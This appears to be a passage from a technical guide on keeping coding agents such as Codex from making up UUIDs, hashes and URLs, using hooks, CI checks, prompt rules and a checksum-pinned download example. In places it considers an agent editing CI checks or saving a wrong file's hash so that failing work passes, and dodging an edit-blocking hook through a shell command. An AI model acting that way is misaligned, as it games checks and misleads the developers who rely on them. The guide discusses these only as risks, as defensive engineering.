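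A check on identifiers has to be an ordinary hook, which makes Codex wait for it to finish. Asynchronous hooks run in the background while the agent continues, and OpenAI's documentation said in May 2026 that Codex skipped them. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reports that they have worked since August 17 but can't block or change a command. The two sources disagree about whether hooks are on by default. OpenAI's page says they are and Vaughan says they aren't, so it is sensible to set `hooks = true` in the configuration file.

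Continuous integration runs a set of checks on a server for every change proposed to a project. The checks can look up each new URL, plugin reference and package, and they work the same way whichever agent or person wrote the code. But they run after the agent has finished, so they can't prevent a refund to the wrong customer or undo the cloning of a malicious repository. An agent might also edit the checks to make its change pass, so a person should have to approve any edits to them.

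### Ask the model to admit that it doesn't know

The weakest methods let the model write the identifier and rely on it not to invent one when it has no source. A prompt might include the instruction, "Copy UUIDs and hashes only from files or command output. If you can't find one, write `UNKNOWN_ID` and tell me."

Such instructions can change a model's behaviour a lot, as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's test, but the models in that test also declined many questions they could have answered.

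Much less is lost by applying the instruction to UUIDs and hashes, because a guess is practically never right. It would mainly rule out the few famous values that the model has memorised, such as the hash of an empty file, and a program can supply those anyway. For URLs, a strict rule would rule out many correct addresses. It therefore makes sense to forbid writing UUIDs and hashes from memory, but to allow a remembered URL if the agent then checks it. No published study appears to have tested either instruction on identifiers.

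If a prompt allows the model to answer "unknown" but the field accepts only UUIDs, the model can't give that answer, so the developer also has to change the schema.

Vaughan's article on *Refusing the Impossible* suggests adding a rule to `AGENTS.md` that tells Codex never to invent package names, and to search or ask if it is uncertain. It also suggests having Codex rephrase each task as a question before starting, because models in the study invented less when users asked questions. But the study didn't test whether models also invent less when they reword a request themselves, and the article doesn't report a test either.

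Training could make models better at declining, and the method Damani and colleagues tested is a promising start. There also seems to be room for models to decline more often, since those in *Refusing the Impossible* almost never refused a possible request. But most developers can't retrain the models they use, so they have to wait for companies like OpenAI to do it. Even a well-trained model will sometimes be confident about a string it has remembered wrongly.

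### Worked example: a pinned download

In the earlier example of the installation script for version 2.4.1 of the parsing library, the developer wants to pin the library, which means every installation should use exactly the same file. The library isn't in a package registry, so the script needs a download URL and a checksum.

The developer gives the agent the version and the full slug, `OWNER/parser`, copied from the library's own website. A small program then requests the repository's releases from GitHub and finds the one labeled 2.4.1 or v2.4.1. The response includes each file's name and download address. The program numbers the files and asks the model which one the project needs, and the model can answer only with one of those numbers or "none".

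The model picks the file for Linux. The program takes the matching URL from GitHub's reply, downloads the file in an isolated container and runs `sha256sum` on it. It compares the result with the checksum that the maintainers publish, and stops if they differ. If they match, it saves the URL and checksum in a file called `parser.lock`. The model can then write the installation script without seeing either value:

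```
set -e
. ./parser.lock
curl -fL -o parser.tar.gz "$PARSER_URL"
echo "$PARSER_SHA256  parser.tar.gz" | sha256sum --check
```

The first line makes the script stop at any error, and the second loads the saved values. The script then downloads the file and checks its hash.

| Value | Who supplies it | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Repository slug and version | The developer | GitHub finds no such repository or release, or a reviewer notices the wrong project |
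| Release label and download URL | GitHub, through the program | The download fails |
| Choice of file | The model, as a number | The library fails its tests on a Linux machine |
| Checksum | `sha256sum`, through the program | It differs from the maintainers' checksum |
| Installation script | The model | Continuous integration runs it on a clean machine |

A `PreToolUse` hook can refuse any edit to `parser.lock`, and any other edit that contains 64 hexadecimal digits in a row. Codex could still change the lockfile with a shell command that the hook doesn't catch, so continuous integration should fetch the URL and the maintainers' checksum again and compare them with the saved ones. This would also expose an agent that had made a failed check pass by saving the hash of the wrong file.

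If an attacker takes over the maintainers' account and publishes a malicious version 2.4.1 with a matching checksum before the developer pins it, all these checks will pass. The developer can reduce that risk by waiting a few days before adopting a new release, or by checking the maintainers' digital signature if the signing key is kept outside that account.
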